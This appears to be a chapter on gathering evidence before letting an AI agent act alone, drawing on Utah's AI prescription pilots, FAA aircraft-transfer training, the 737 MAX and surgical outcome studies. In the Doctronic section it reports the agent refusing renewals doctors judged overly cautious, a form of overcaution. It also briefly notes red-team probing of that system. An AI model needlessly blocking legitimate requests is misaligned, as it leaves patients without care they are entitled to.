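Neither a two-year nor a three-year renewal interval produces much evidence about a rare operation. A surgeon who performs one four times a year has done it eight times when a two-year renewal comes due. If she makes a serious error in one case out of ten, she has a 43% chance of completing all eight without one. A three-year interval gives twelve cases and lowers that chance to 28%, but a surgeon who should stop keeps operating for another year before the review.

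Hospitals can obtain such doctors' records from another hospital where they do the same operation, observe their next few cases, or let the privilege lapse. The other hospital's record partly reflects its nurses, equipment and patients. Requiring a minimum number of cases avoids that problem but can leave a rural area with nobody allowed to do the operation. The shop, which has three account closures a week, can gather evidence more easily by running the agent on hundreds of invented closures in an afternoon. The results would be good evidence if the agent behaves in tests as it does at work.

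### Utah's agent for renewing prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, which normally requires a licensed prescriber. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

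A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. It passes complicated cases and conflicting records to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Utah's waiver covers only these renewals, not Doctronic's other services, so the state permitted a type of decision, not the agent as a whole.

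That still leaves open how finely to divide the decisions. "Renew a prescription" is a decision class, but so is "renew a blood thinner", and an agent could be good at renewals on average but bad at renewing blood thinners. The choice of classes determines how many supervised cases the agent needs.

### 250 patients, or 250 for each class of drug

Reports on the pilot describe its supervision plan differently. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. HLTH (2026), a health industry events company, instead reported a review of the first 250 refills, followed by a period in which doctors check 10% of cases.

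Neither version fully matches the contract. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the agent has issued it. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

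These counts cover all drugs together. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine groups, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs, but does not refer to these groups in its review stages. The state also does not mention a count for each group in its later descriptions of the pilot.

If all 250 reviews were clean, the formula from the previous section would put the agent's overall error rate below 1.2%. That result would be much weaker evidence of the error rate on any one part of the list, which has since shrunk to 191 drugs. The table spreads 250 clean reviews evenly over those drugs.

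| What the reviews cover | Clean reviews | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| All 191 drugs together | 250 | 1.2% |
| An average group out of nine | about 28 | about 10% |
| The five blood thinners on the list | about 7 | about 35% |
| A single drug | 1.3 | no useful limit |

Common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs probably account for many renewal requests, so some rarer drugs may not come up at all among the first 250 patients. Patients can renew more than one drug, which adds some reviews, but not enough to change this.

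The version in the law firm's note would have required 250 reviews for each of the nine groups, or 2,250 in total, and could have shown that the error rate was below 1.2% in each group. Even then, a rare heart drug would share a group with the most common blood pressure tablets, and doctors might find no errors in the group without having checked any renewals of that drug. To get 250 reviews for every drug, doctors would have to check 47,750 renewals.

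The final stage has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets five wrong. Doctors who review 5% to 10% of the renewals would see one of the errors every two to four months on average. A drug that accounts for 1% of renewals would appear in the sample six to twelve times a year, unless the doctors choose to review more cases of rare or dangerous drugs.

The contract also doesn't specify what results the agent must achieve to move to the next stage, though it names the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the agent. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the agent must first demonstrate "consistent safety". Officials can therefore hold it back after the 250th patient, but outsiders can't tell in advance what result would make them do so.

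### What the doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the request. In 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

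The 97% figure is biased upward, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, which could turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. If the second doctor had read every case, they would probably have objected to some renewals that the first had approved. But not every objection means the agent made an error. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other.

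Agreement is also a limited measure of safety because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the doctor would not know about it either. The doctors also work for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its application with a comparison of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the company found that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewals are a different kind of decision, and doctors accepted 91% of the agent's renewal recommendations at first reading. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not measure a drop in skill. But a regulator who had used the first figure to predict the result for renewals would have expected far fewer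 objections.

The agent erred towards caution. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and when it passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor found this overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would make the agent more useful, but the agent would also start to approve cases it used to hand over, and the record of approved renewals contains the least evidence about those cases. The contract does not restart the count of 250 patients after such a change.

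About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The disagreements Doctronic had analysed posed anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have solid evidence of benefits. A doctor had to authorise every prescription, so the safety record reflects the agent and the doctor working together.

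### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, not paperwork. Each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

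The state refused the next day. Officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the agent asks most of the questions a doctor would ask, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it does not address the board's concern about the later stages, in which the agent would issue renewals before any doctor had seen them.

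The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a better reply to the board in May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It pointed out that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. Doctors work through queues of requests with little review of recent test results, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. Running out of medicine also harms patients, and the office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their drugs as prescribed. An agent that replaces a hurried approval or a missed refill may be an improvement even though it falls short of a proper consultation.

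But the office also conceded the board's strongest point, that the agent has only a record of dispensed drugs and the patient's answers, while a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. The missing information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers, because the right treatment depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood since the last visit. The office did not want to require access to a patient's full medical record, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access or offer a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline both.

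The dispute became less hostile over the summer. In June, the Utah Medical Board (2026) discussed a joint working group with the AI office, and the office has since set one up. A representative of the national federation of medical boards told the board that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and does not cover autonomous use. A week later, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards.

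### From one bundle to separate conditions

In the same May memorandum, the state began to set different rules for different drugs on its list. It proposed to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and, for the same reasons, other drugs of that type. Before each renewal of three blood thinners, the agent would ask about unusual bleeding, signs of a stroke, recent painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The agent could not renew short courses of steroids, and long-term users of the steroid prednisone would have to see a doctor by day 60. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test.

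By the time the state presented to the medical board, it had removed one drug from the list, presumably flecainide, and clarified the process for certain others. The pilot thus developed in the opposite direction from the hospitals, starting with a bundle of 192 drugs and then moving towards special conditions for the riskiest ones. Medical knowledge drove the change. Doctors and pharmacists already knew which drugs could do serious harm if the agent missed something, so they did not have to wait for a patient to be injured.

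The conditions also do not match the contract's nine groups. Chlorthalidone and amlodipine are both blood pressure drugs in the cardiovascular group, but the office proposed a blood test only for chlorthalidone. The important difference is whether a safe renewal depends on information the agent does not have. The shop could define its own classes the same way. Refunds for a parcel that the courier's records show as lost and for a dress that "arrived damaged" may both cost $40, but for the dress the agent has only the customer's word.

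For a class defined like this, a safeguard can be more useful than a longer record. Seven clean renewals of blood thinners are almost no evidence that the agent is safe, and it may take years to collect 299. A rule that requires the agent to refer patients to a doctor if they report bleeding works from the first day, provided that the agent asks about bleeding and the patient answers honestly.

### A narrower permission for acne

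In October 2026, a second company began a pilot in Utah with a much shorter list. Nolla Health's agent issues first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the agent treats only adults, does not treat severe acne, and can choose only from topical treatments that doctors approved in advance. It prescribes no oral drugs, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

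| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a first prescription |
| Drugs | 192 at signing, in nine groups | A short list of acne treatments for the skin |
| A doctor approves each one beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | A stage of 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | A weekly sample |
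| Error rate shown before release, if all reviews are clean | Below 1.2% | Below 3% |

Some press reports, such as Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describe Nolla's stages as the first 100 and the first 500 prescriptions rather than patients. The difference is small as long as most patients receive one prescription.

Nolla's agent needs fewer than half as many reviews as Doctronic's before it acts alone, yet its record may be easier to interpret because all 100 reviews concern one condition and a few similar treatments. That makes them much closer to repeated trials of the same decision. A wrong cream is also likely to do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, which justifies a looser limit. But Nolla's agent has a harder task in one respect, because it has to judge the acne itself from photographs and a questionnaire. When Doctronic's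 agent renews a drug, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the treatment. If Nolla's agent misjudges a kind of case that makes up 2% of patients, doctors will see about two such cases in the first 100.

The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the agent's recommendations in real cases. If the rate were exactly 96%, the chance of completing 100 reviews without a disagreement would be under 2%. Nolla's first stage therefore cannot work as a test that allows no failures, and someone has to decide which disagreements are serious enough to delay the next stage.

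Utah did learn from its first contract. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later asked it to delete the clause. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has its own reason to keep the agent from going beyond what the evidence supports.

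Utah is also considering a broader form of permission. One of several long-term options in its presentation to the medical board is a licence for AI modelled on a doctor's, with FDA-evaluated training, a state-monitored "digital residency", and enforcement afterwards. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, thinks the Doctronic pilot already amounts to giving "something that is not human a medical license". Such a licence would cover the whole agent. In a hospital, a doctor's licence only allows her to apply for permission, and she still has to show that she can do each procedure on her list.

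## How aviation decides whether one qualification covers another aircraft

A pilot also needs more than a licence. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grants permission in layers, from broad groups of aircraft down to single models. When a manufacturer builds an aircraft that resembles an older one, the FAA must decide whether pilots of the old one may fly the new one. It puts pilots who know only the old aircraft into the new one and watches how they fly, whereas hospitals leave similar questions largely to a committee's judgement.

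### The layers of a pilot's permission

The broadest permission is the pilot certificate, which determines the kind of flying a person may do. A private pilot can take friends along but can't fly for an airline. The certificate also lists aircraft categories, such as airplane or glider, and classes within them, such as single-engine airplanes that operate from land. Within a class, a pilot may fly most small propeller aircraft without a new test.

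Some airplane features require extra training wherever they occur. The federal rule *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, in the eCFR, requires a pilot to get an instructor's signature before flying an airplane with a tailwheel, an engine of more than 200 horsepower, or a pressurized cabin for flight above 25,000 feet. The tailwheel signature covers every tailwheel airplane in the pilot's class, whatever the model. Similarly, changing an address, changing a login email and closing an account all depend on verifying the customer's identity, so the shop could test that skill once for all three.

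The narrowest layer is the type rating, which allows a pilot to command one type of aircraft. Pilots need one for any large aircraft (above 12,500 pounds at takeoff), any jet airplane, any "powered-lift" aircraft (one that takes off vertically and then flies on wings), and any other model the FAA specifies. For pilots' ratings, federal rules define a type as a make and basic model, including modifications that "do not change its handling or flight characteristics", so a new cabin alone doesn't make an aircraft a new type.

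A type rating doesn't expire, but a pilot needs recent practice to use it. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016) defines recency of experience as a required number of takeoffs and landings, with the pilot alone at the controls, within a set period. To carry passengers, a pilot usually needs three of each in the previous 90 days, in the same type if the aircraft requires a type rating. An AI agent's tools and the shop's policies can change while the agent isn't using them, even though the agent itself doesn't get rusty. If the agent has not accepted a late return for three months, a member of staff could check the next three. That would catch a broken tool, but three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

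### Comparing two aircraft on paper

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (September 2025), a circular that replaced the 2016 guidance, describes the procedure for comparing aircraft. A Flight Standardization Board is a group of FAA staff who evaluate an aircraft and decide what its pilots need to learn. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, which pilots already fly, and a candidate aircraft, which it wants their qualification to cover. The manufacturer then lists the differences in two tables, one for design and one for manoeuvres. Each line records whether the difference changes how the aircraft flies, whether it changes a procedure, and how much training and checking pilots need for it, on a scale from A to E.

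| Level | Typical difference | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An updated version of a familiar engine | A handout or a new manual page | None at the time |
| B | A system that works much like the old one | A video, lecture or computer lesson | An oral, written or computer test |
| C | A new navigation computer | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | A test on such a device |
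| D | A change that affects several linked skills | Practice on a device that reproduces flight in real time | A partial flight check on such a device |
| E | Major differences, usually in handling | A high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | A full flight check |

If the differences between two aircraft require training no higher than level D, a pilot's qualification on one can count toward the other. Aircraft with the same type certificate (the FAA's approval of a design) get the same type rating. If they come from one manufacturer but have different type certificates, their ratings can be "in common", which lets a pilot with one rating earn the other through a shorter course and a check of the differences alone. Level E normally means a separate type rating, with a few exceptions. For example, a head-up display can require level E training without creating a new type.

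Moving from aircraft X to aircraft Y has a separate entry from moving from Y to X, because one may take more training than the other. The same asymmetry probably applies to the shop's decisions. An agent that handles refunds over $50 well, including the fraud checks, can probably handle small ones, but good results on small refunds are weaker evidence that it can handle large ones.

The overall level for a pair of aircraft is the highest level in the tables. Read literally, this rule puts a pair with one level D difference at D and a pair with thirty level B differences at B, even if a pilot would struggle to keep all thirty in mind in an emergency.

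### Six tests with real pilots

The tables are a proposal, which the FAA checks with up to six tests unless the changes plainly don't affect handling, as with a higher passenger limit or a conversion to carry cargo. The FAA selects the test pilots, who may all be its employees. For airliners with 30 or more seats, however, they must include airline pilots with varying experience, from both the United States and abroad.

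| Test | Purpose | Pilots' preparation | If they pass | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | To see whether the two aircraft are nearly equivalent | Current on the base aircraft, untrained on the candidate | Level A or B, with a shared rating | Usually T2 and T3 |
| T2 | To compare handling | Current on the base aircraft, untrained on the candidate | T3 follows | Level E, a separate rating and T5 |
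| T3 | To test the proposed differences training | Current on the base aircraft, with the new training | Level B, C or D | Better training and a retest, or level E |
| T4 | To relax a requirement for regular practice | Agreed for each case | The looser requirement applies | The old one stays |
| T5 | To test a complete course for a new type | The complete course | The FAA accepts the course | A revised course and usually a retest |
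| T6 | To see whether landings in one aircraft count as recent practice in the other | Refreshed on the base aircraft, untrained on the candidate | They count | They don't count |

T2 measures transfer most directly. Each pilot flies a set of normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft, then repeats them in the candidate aircraft without any training. The examiners judge how well the pilot flies and how much harder the manoeuvres are in the candidate. A safety pilot from the manufacturer may run checklists and set up systems, but may not help with the handling. The first flight provides a baseline. If a pilot flies poorly in both aircraft, the candidate is probably not the cause. T6 works in much the same way and requires at least three takeoffs and landings without the autopilot.

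T3 determines how much training closes the remaining gap. After the differences training, the pilots take a flight check, then fly as they would on an airline's routes, with ordinary weather, airports and air traffic control, and sometimes with equipment out of service. The FAA adds this second part, which a pilot can fail even after passing the check, because a check samples a pilot's skill only "in a limited and highly structured environment". Examiners choose the scenarios according to how likely a failure is, how bad its consequences would be and how quickly a pilot would have to notice it.

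However, the tests involve few pilots. The FAA sets no minimum and agrees on a number with the manufacturer for each project. By the formula from the statistics section, if ten pilots all pass, up to 26% of similar pilots might still fail. The board can also attribute one pilot's repeated failures to a bad day rather than to the aircraft, which is sometimes fair but weakens a small test further. The result relies heavily on the examiners' expertise and on the assumption that pilots with the same training are much alike.

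### The 757 and the 767

The Boeing 757 and 767 have different type certificates, and the 767 is wider and generally heavier, with two aisles instead of one. But Boeing developed them side by side, with nearly identical cockpits and similar handling, and the FAA treats their type ratings as common. A pilot who qualifies on one can fly the other after differences training, and several large airlines have assigned the same pilots to both.

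Under the current circular, such a pair would go through T2 and T3. Pilots who knew only the 757 would fly the chosen manoeuvres in it, then try them in the 767. If they coped with the extra weight and size, Boeing would train them in the remaining differences, and they would take a check and fly realistic routes. Landings in one aircraft could then count as recent practice in the other, so an airline would not have to schedule each pilot on both just to keep the qualification current.

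The 757 and the smaller 737 look more alike from the cabin because both have a single aisle, yet they require separate type ratings. The shop could also be misled by resemblance when it defines its own classes. Small and large refunds look alike because both send money back, but the skills they need may differ more than those needed for a small refund and a replacement, which both depend mainly on whether the customer's complaint is genuine.

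### How the 737 MAX got two hours of training

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737 NG instead of designing a new aircraft. On the resulting 737 MAX, the engines sat higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall. Boeing fixed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each MAX had two such sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

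The fullest official account of the training decision is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it criticizes both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but it quotes internal documents at length. They show that long before the FAA compared the MAX with the NG, Boeing had decided the result should be that NG pilots needed no more than level B training, which involves no simulator. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. The committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing publicly announced that NG pilots would not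 need a simulator course.

FAA evaluators in Seattle disagreed at first. In May 2015 they listed six new systems that might require more training, including changes to the spoilers, the displays and the warnings about steep banking. They thought pilots would need a full flight simulator to train on one of the six, which helps control lift. MCAS was not on the list. Boeing had presented it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on the NG. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasizing that MCAS was a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact".

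In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. In August 2016, after flight tests, the evaluators who set the training settled on level B. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours.

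Boeing had evidence that this was not enough. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". The company's safety analysis assumed a response in about four seconds, according to CBS News. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the test.

### The crashes and what followed

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. The crew landed safely but did not report everything that had happened. The following day, another crew struggled with the same fault in the same aircraft and crashed into the sea, killing all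 189 people on board.

The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the accidents why the fault was so hard to handle. Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset the system, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so the movements added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

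On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. On the FAA's training scale, a new page in the manual is level A training. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX in November 2020. Under the new design, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down so far that the pilots lose control through the column. US airline pilots had to complete special training before they could fly the MAX again. The aviation news outlet AIN (2020) reported that the draft requirements included a demonstration of MCAS in a full flight simulator for every pilot. Boeing had recommended simulator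 training in January 2020, after years of opposing it.

It is uncertain whether level D training would have prevented the crashes. Simulator sessions on the six systems that worried the evaluators might not have included an MCAS failure, because most of the people designing the sessions would not have thought to simulate one. The FAA also relied mainly on a better design, so that safety would no longer depend on how fast pilots reacted. Its review deliberately left out maintenance and the quality of airlines' training, which may also have contributed to the crashes.

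The case shows how a comparison of handling can mislead. Boeing designed the MAX to feel like the NG, partly by adding MCAS. A pilot who moved from one to the other on a normal day would notice little, which is the result needed to pass T2. But MCAS, which made the two aircraft feel the same near a stall, also introduced a difference that pilots would meet only when a sensor failed. A test can include such a failure only if somebody tells the examiners that the system exists and what it can do.

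Boeing's managers defended the goal of similarity on safety grounds. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that a pilot might fly an NG and a MAX on the same day and should not have to keep remembering which one he was in. This is a reasonable argument for making two aircraft alike, but it doesn't justify leaving a difference out of the manual.

### What the 2025 revision changed

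Congress responded with a law on aircraft certification in December 2020, and the 2025 circular puts parts of it into practice. Manufacturers should now give the FAA the safety-critical details of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the aircraft or changes its path or speed. The circular specifically includes software that an aircraft needs for its handling to meet the rules, which describes MCAS without naming it.

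Airliner manufacturers should also explain their assumptions about how pilots will respond to new kinds of serious failure, and how long pilots have before the effects get worse. If this had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to defend its four-second assumption, and the ten-second test would have been hard to ignore. For derivative designs, the FAA wants manufacturers to list the changes they consider irrelevant to pilots and provide any data behind that judgement. This could reveal a difference that the company has wrongly dismissed.

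The FAA now also wants the choice of base aircraft to show both the most significant differences and "the aggregate changes" over the design's life. If it compares each version only with the one before it, each difference can be small while the total becomes large. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design. Leverkuhn told the committee that Boeing and the FAA had both concluded that a pilot could not be expected to switch among the MAX, the NG and the older 737 Classic on any given day, although the MAX was close enough to the NG. The FAA also states that differences can together exceed level D even if none does alone, which corrects the weakness of using the highest level in the tables.

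The circular gives no formula for adding up differences, so the board still has to judge their combined effect. It is also guidance, although some of its information requirements are based on binding law. Most importantly, the manufacturer still lists the differences and proposes the tests. The new rules make it harder to leave something out by calling it an extension of an old system, but they can't reveal a difference that nobody at the manufacturer has noticed.

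### Trying the method on a new kind of decision

The procedure suits a new decision class well. Suppose the shop's agent has a good record on refunds under $50, which are the base, and the shop wants it to handle larger refunds, which are the candidate. The shop would first list the differences, such as a fraud check, a second payment tool and more customers who lie. It would then copy T2 by giving the agent several hundred invented cases of each kind with only its existing instructions. If the agent fails 1% of the small refunds and 1.2% of the large ones, its skill carries over to large refunds. If it fails 12% of the large ones, the shop should treat them as a separate class that needs its own instructions and record.

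To copy T3, the shop would add instructions for large refunds and test the agent again, first on single, straightforward requests and then on whole conversations. During a conversation, a customer might change her mind, ask for three things at once or write while the courier's tracking system is down. Most agents would probably do worse on the conversations, and the shop would learn more from those failures than from another hundred straightforward requests.

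Comparing two classes directly, with hundreds of cases in each, also gives the shop a sound reason to pool them or keep them apart, which its twelve short records could not provide.

Once a few pilots have passed, though, the FAA applies the finding to thousands of others, because human pilots learn in similar ways and have similar limits. The shop's result applies only to the agent it tested. A different model might find large refunds easy and address changes hard, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison. But every copy of the same agent has the same skills, so the shop doesn't have to worry that it tested an unusually good one.

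### Where the comparison with a new model breaks down

A new model version is a harder case because the aviation procedure keeps the same pilot and changes the aircraft. Replacing the model while keeping the shop's decision classes is closer to replacing the pilot, and a regulator would not give a new pilot a type rating because the previous one flew well. A developer may argue that the new model is a refinement of the old one, but the shop needs evidence of that before it applies any of the old model's record to the new one. A later section covers controlled tests of successive models.

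The difference levels are still useful for deciding how much to retest after a change. The shop could set up a scale of its own, for example like this:

| Change to the agent | Rough equivalent | What the shop does before release |
|---|---|---|
| The courier has a new phone number | A | Updates the instructions |
| The returns period drops from 30 days to 14 | B | Asks the agent a set of questions about the new rule |
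| A new tool issues refunds | C | Tests that tool on invented orders |
| The agent may now combine refunds and replacements | D | Runs whole simulated conversations |
| The shop installs a new model | E | Tests every class again and restores supervision |

The rule about accumulated changes applies here too. Suppose each of ten updates raises the failure rate on address changes by 0.2 percentage points. Comparing each version only with the previous one would probably miss every increase, but together they would raise a 1% failure rate to 3%. The shop should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally approved. It also has to tell its staff what has changed. People who supervised the old agent know where it tended to go wrong, and if the developer replaces the model without notice, they will keep checking for the old agent's mistakes.

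AI agents are clearly easier to test than pilots. The FAA can't have 3,000 pilots try to land a new aircraft when some of them might crash, but the shop can test an agent on 3,000 invented account closures overnight. Accident data on pilots new to an aircraft type, which the next section covers, become available only after people have been hurt.

Engineers can list every change between two aircraft, down to each wire and line of software, but nobody can do the same for two language models. A developer can describe the new training data, features and test scores. However, the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that changed together, and no table shows how those changes affect behaviour, such as by making the model more likely to believe a customer who sounds upset. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual even though its engineers knew what it did, whereas the developer of a new model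 may not know that there is anything to disclose.

The shop can build a partial substitute by running the old and new models on the same few thousand past messages, without carrying out any of their decisions. Staff would then read every case where the decisions differ. This would produce a table of differences based on the models' behaviour rather than their design. It would miss any mistake that both models make, and any difference that appears only with a kind of message the shop has never received.

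## Outcome records of surgeons and pilots: does skill carry over?

The rules of medicine and aviation are based on the assumption that certain skills go together, and records of deaths and accidents provide a way to check it. Most of the medical studies check it indirectly, using volume, the number of operations of one kind that a surgeon or hospital performs. If skill at one operation carries over to another, a high volume of the first should go with fewer deaths after the second. Surgeons improve with practice, whereas an AI agent whose model stays fixed does not get better at refunds by issuing more of them. The shop can still learn from these records which skills tend to go together, and why.

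### Safer pancreatic surgery in hospitals that operate on lungs

Urbach and Baxter (2004), in *Does it matter what a hospital is “high volume” for*, studied 31,632 patients who had one of five major operations in Ontario between 1994 and 1999. For each operation, they divided the hospitals by how often they performed it into a busier and a less busy group, with about half the patients in each. They then compared deaths within 30 days, adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. They repeated the comparison four times for the same patients, each time sorting the hospitals by how often they performed a different one of the other operations.

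The table gives the odds of death in the busy hospitals relative to the others, so a number below 1 means patients in busy hospitals did better. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes 1.

| Deaths after surgery on the | Busy with gullet | Busy with bowel | Busy with pancreas | Busy with lung | Busy with aorta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullet | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
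| Bowel | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Pancreas | 0.48* | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.36* | 0.75 |
| Lung | 0.64* | 0.62* | 0.88 | 0.64* | 0.90 |
| Aorta | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.64* | 0.62* |

Pancreatic patients were much safer in hospitals that did a lot of lung surgery (0.36, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57), where 19 of 332 died, compared with 47 of 354 elsewhere. They were not clearly safer in hospitals that did a lot of pancreatic surgery (0.76, from 0.44 to 1.32).

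Operating on lungs probably doesn't make a surgeon better at removing part of a pancreas, and different surgeons usually do the two operations. Urbach and Baxter suggest that hospitals that do a lot of complex surgery also share features such as intensive care units with full-time specialists, and radiologists who can treat complications without another operation. These would help any patient who gets into trouble after major surgery. If they are right, performance carries over between two activities when the same thing causes success in both, and how similar the activities look is a poor guide to whether it will.

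*Relationship between surgeon volume and outcomes*, a review of earlier reviews, quotes a suggestion that the number of operations a surgeon performs may matter more when the hospital stay is short, as with clearing a neck artery, because the result depends on what happens in the operating room. The same suggestion holds that the number the hospital performs may matter more when patients stay long and need intensive care.

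But the Ontario data can't settle the matter. Urbach and Baxter did not measure intensive care, and if intensive care explained everything, hospitals busy with aortic surgery should also have had clearly fewer deaths after lung surgery. The estimate for those deaths was 0.90, with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit or some harm. The test of pancreatic experience was also weak, because a hospital counted as busy if it did more than about five pancreatic operations a year. Only 66 pancreatic patients died, and the intervals for 0.76 and 0.36 overlap, so lung volume may not be the better predictor.

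Some of the agreement in the table is also misleading. For gullet patients, sorting hospitals by volume of gullet surgery or by volume of lung surgery gives the same number of patients and deaths in each group, so the groups almost certainly contain the same hospitals. Gullet and bowel surgery are a better test because their volumes were only weakly correlated (0.17). Gullet patients did about equally well at hospitals that did a lot of gullet surgery and at hospitals that did a lot of bowel surgery, although neither result is clear on its own.

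### The same surgeon, other operations

Practising one operation may not make a surgeon better at others. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016) examined this in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, using Medicare records of 25,152 surgeons and 695,987 patients aged 66 or older. They defined specialisation as one operation's share of all the operations a surgeon performs. Suppose two surgeons each replace 40 heart valves a year, but one does 40 other operations and the other does 160. If practice at other operations helped with valves, the second surgeon should get better results.

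More specialised surgeons usually did better. The table compares the top and bottom quarters of surgeons, first by specialisation and then by how many times they performed the operation, adjusting each estimate for the other factor.

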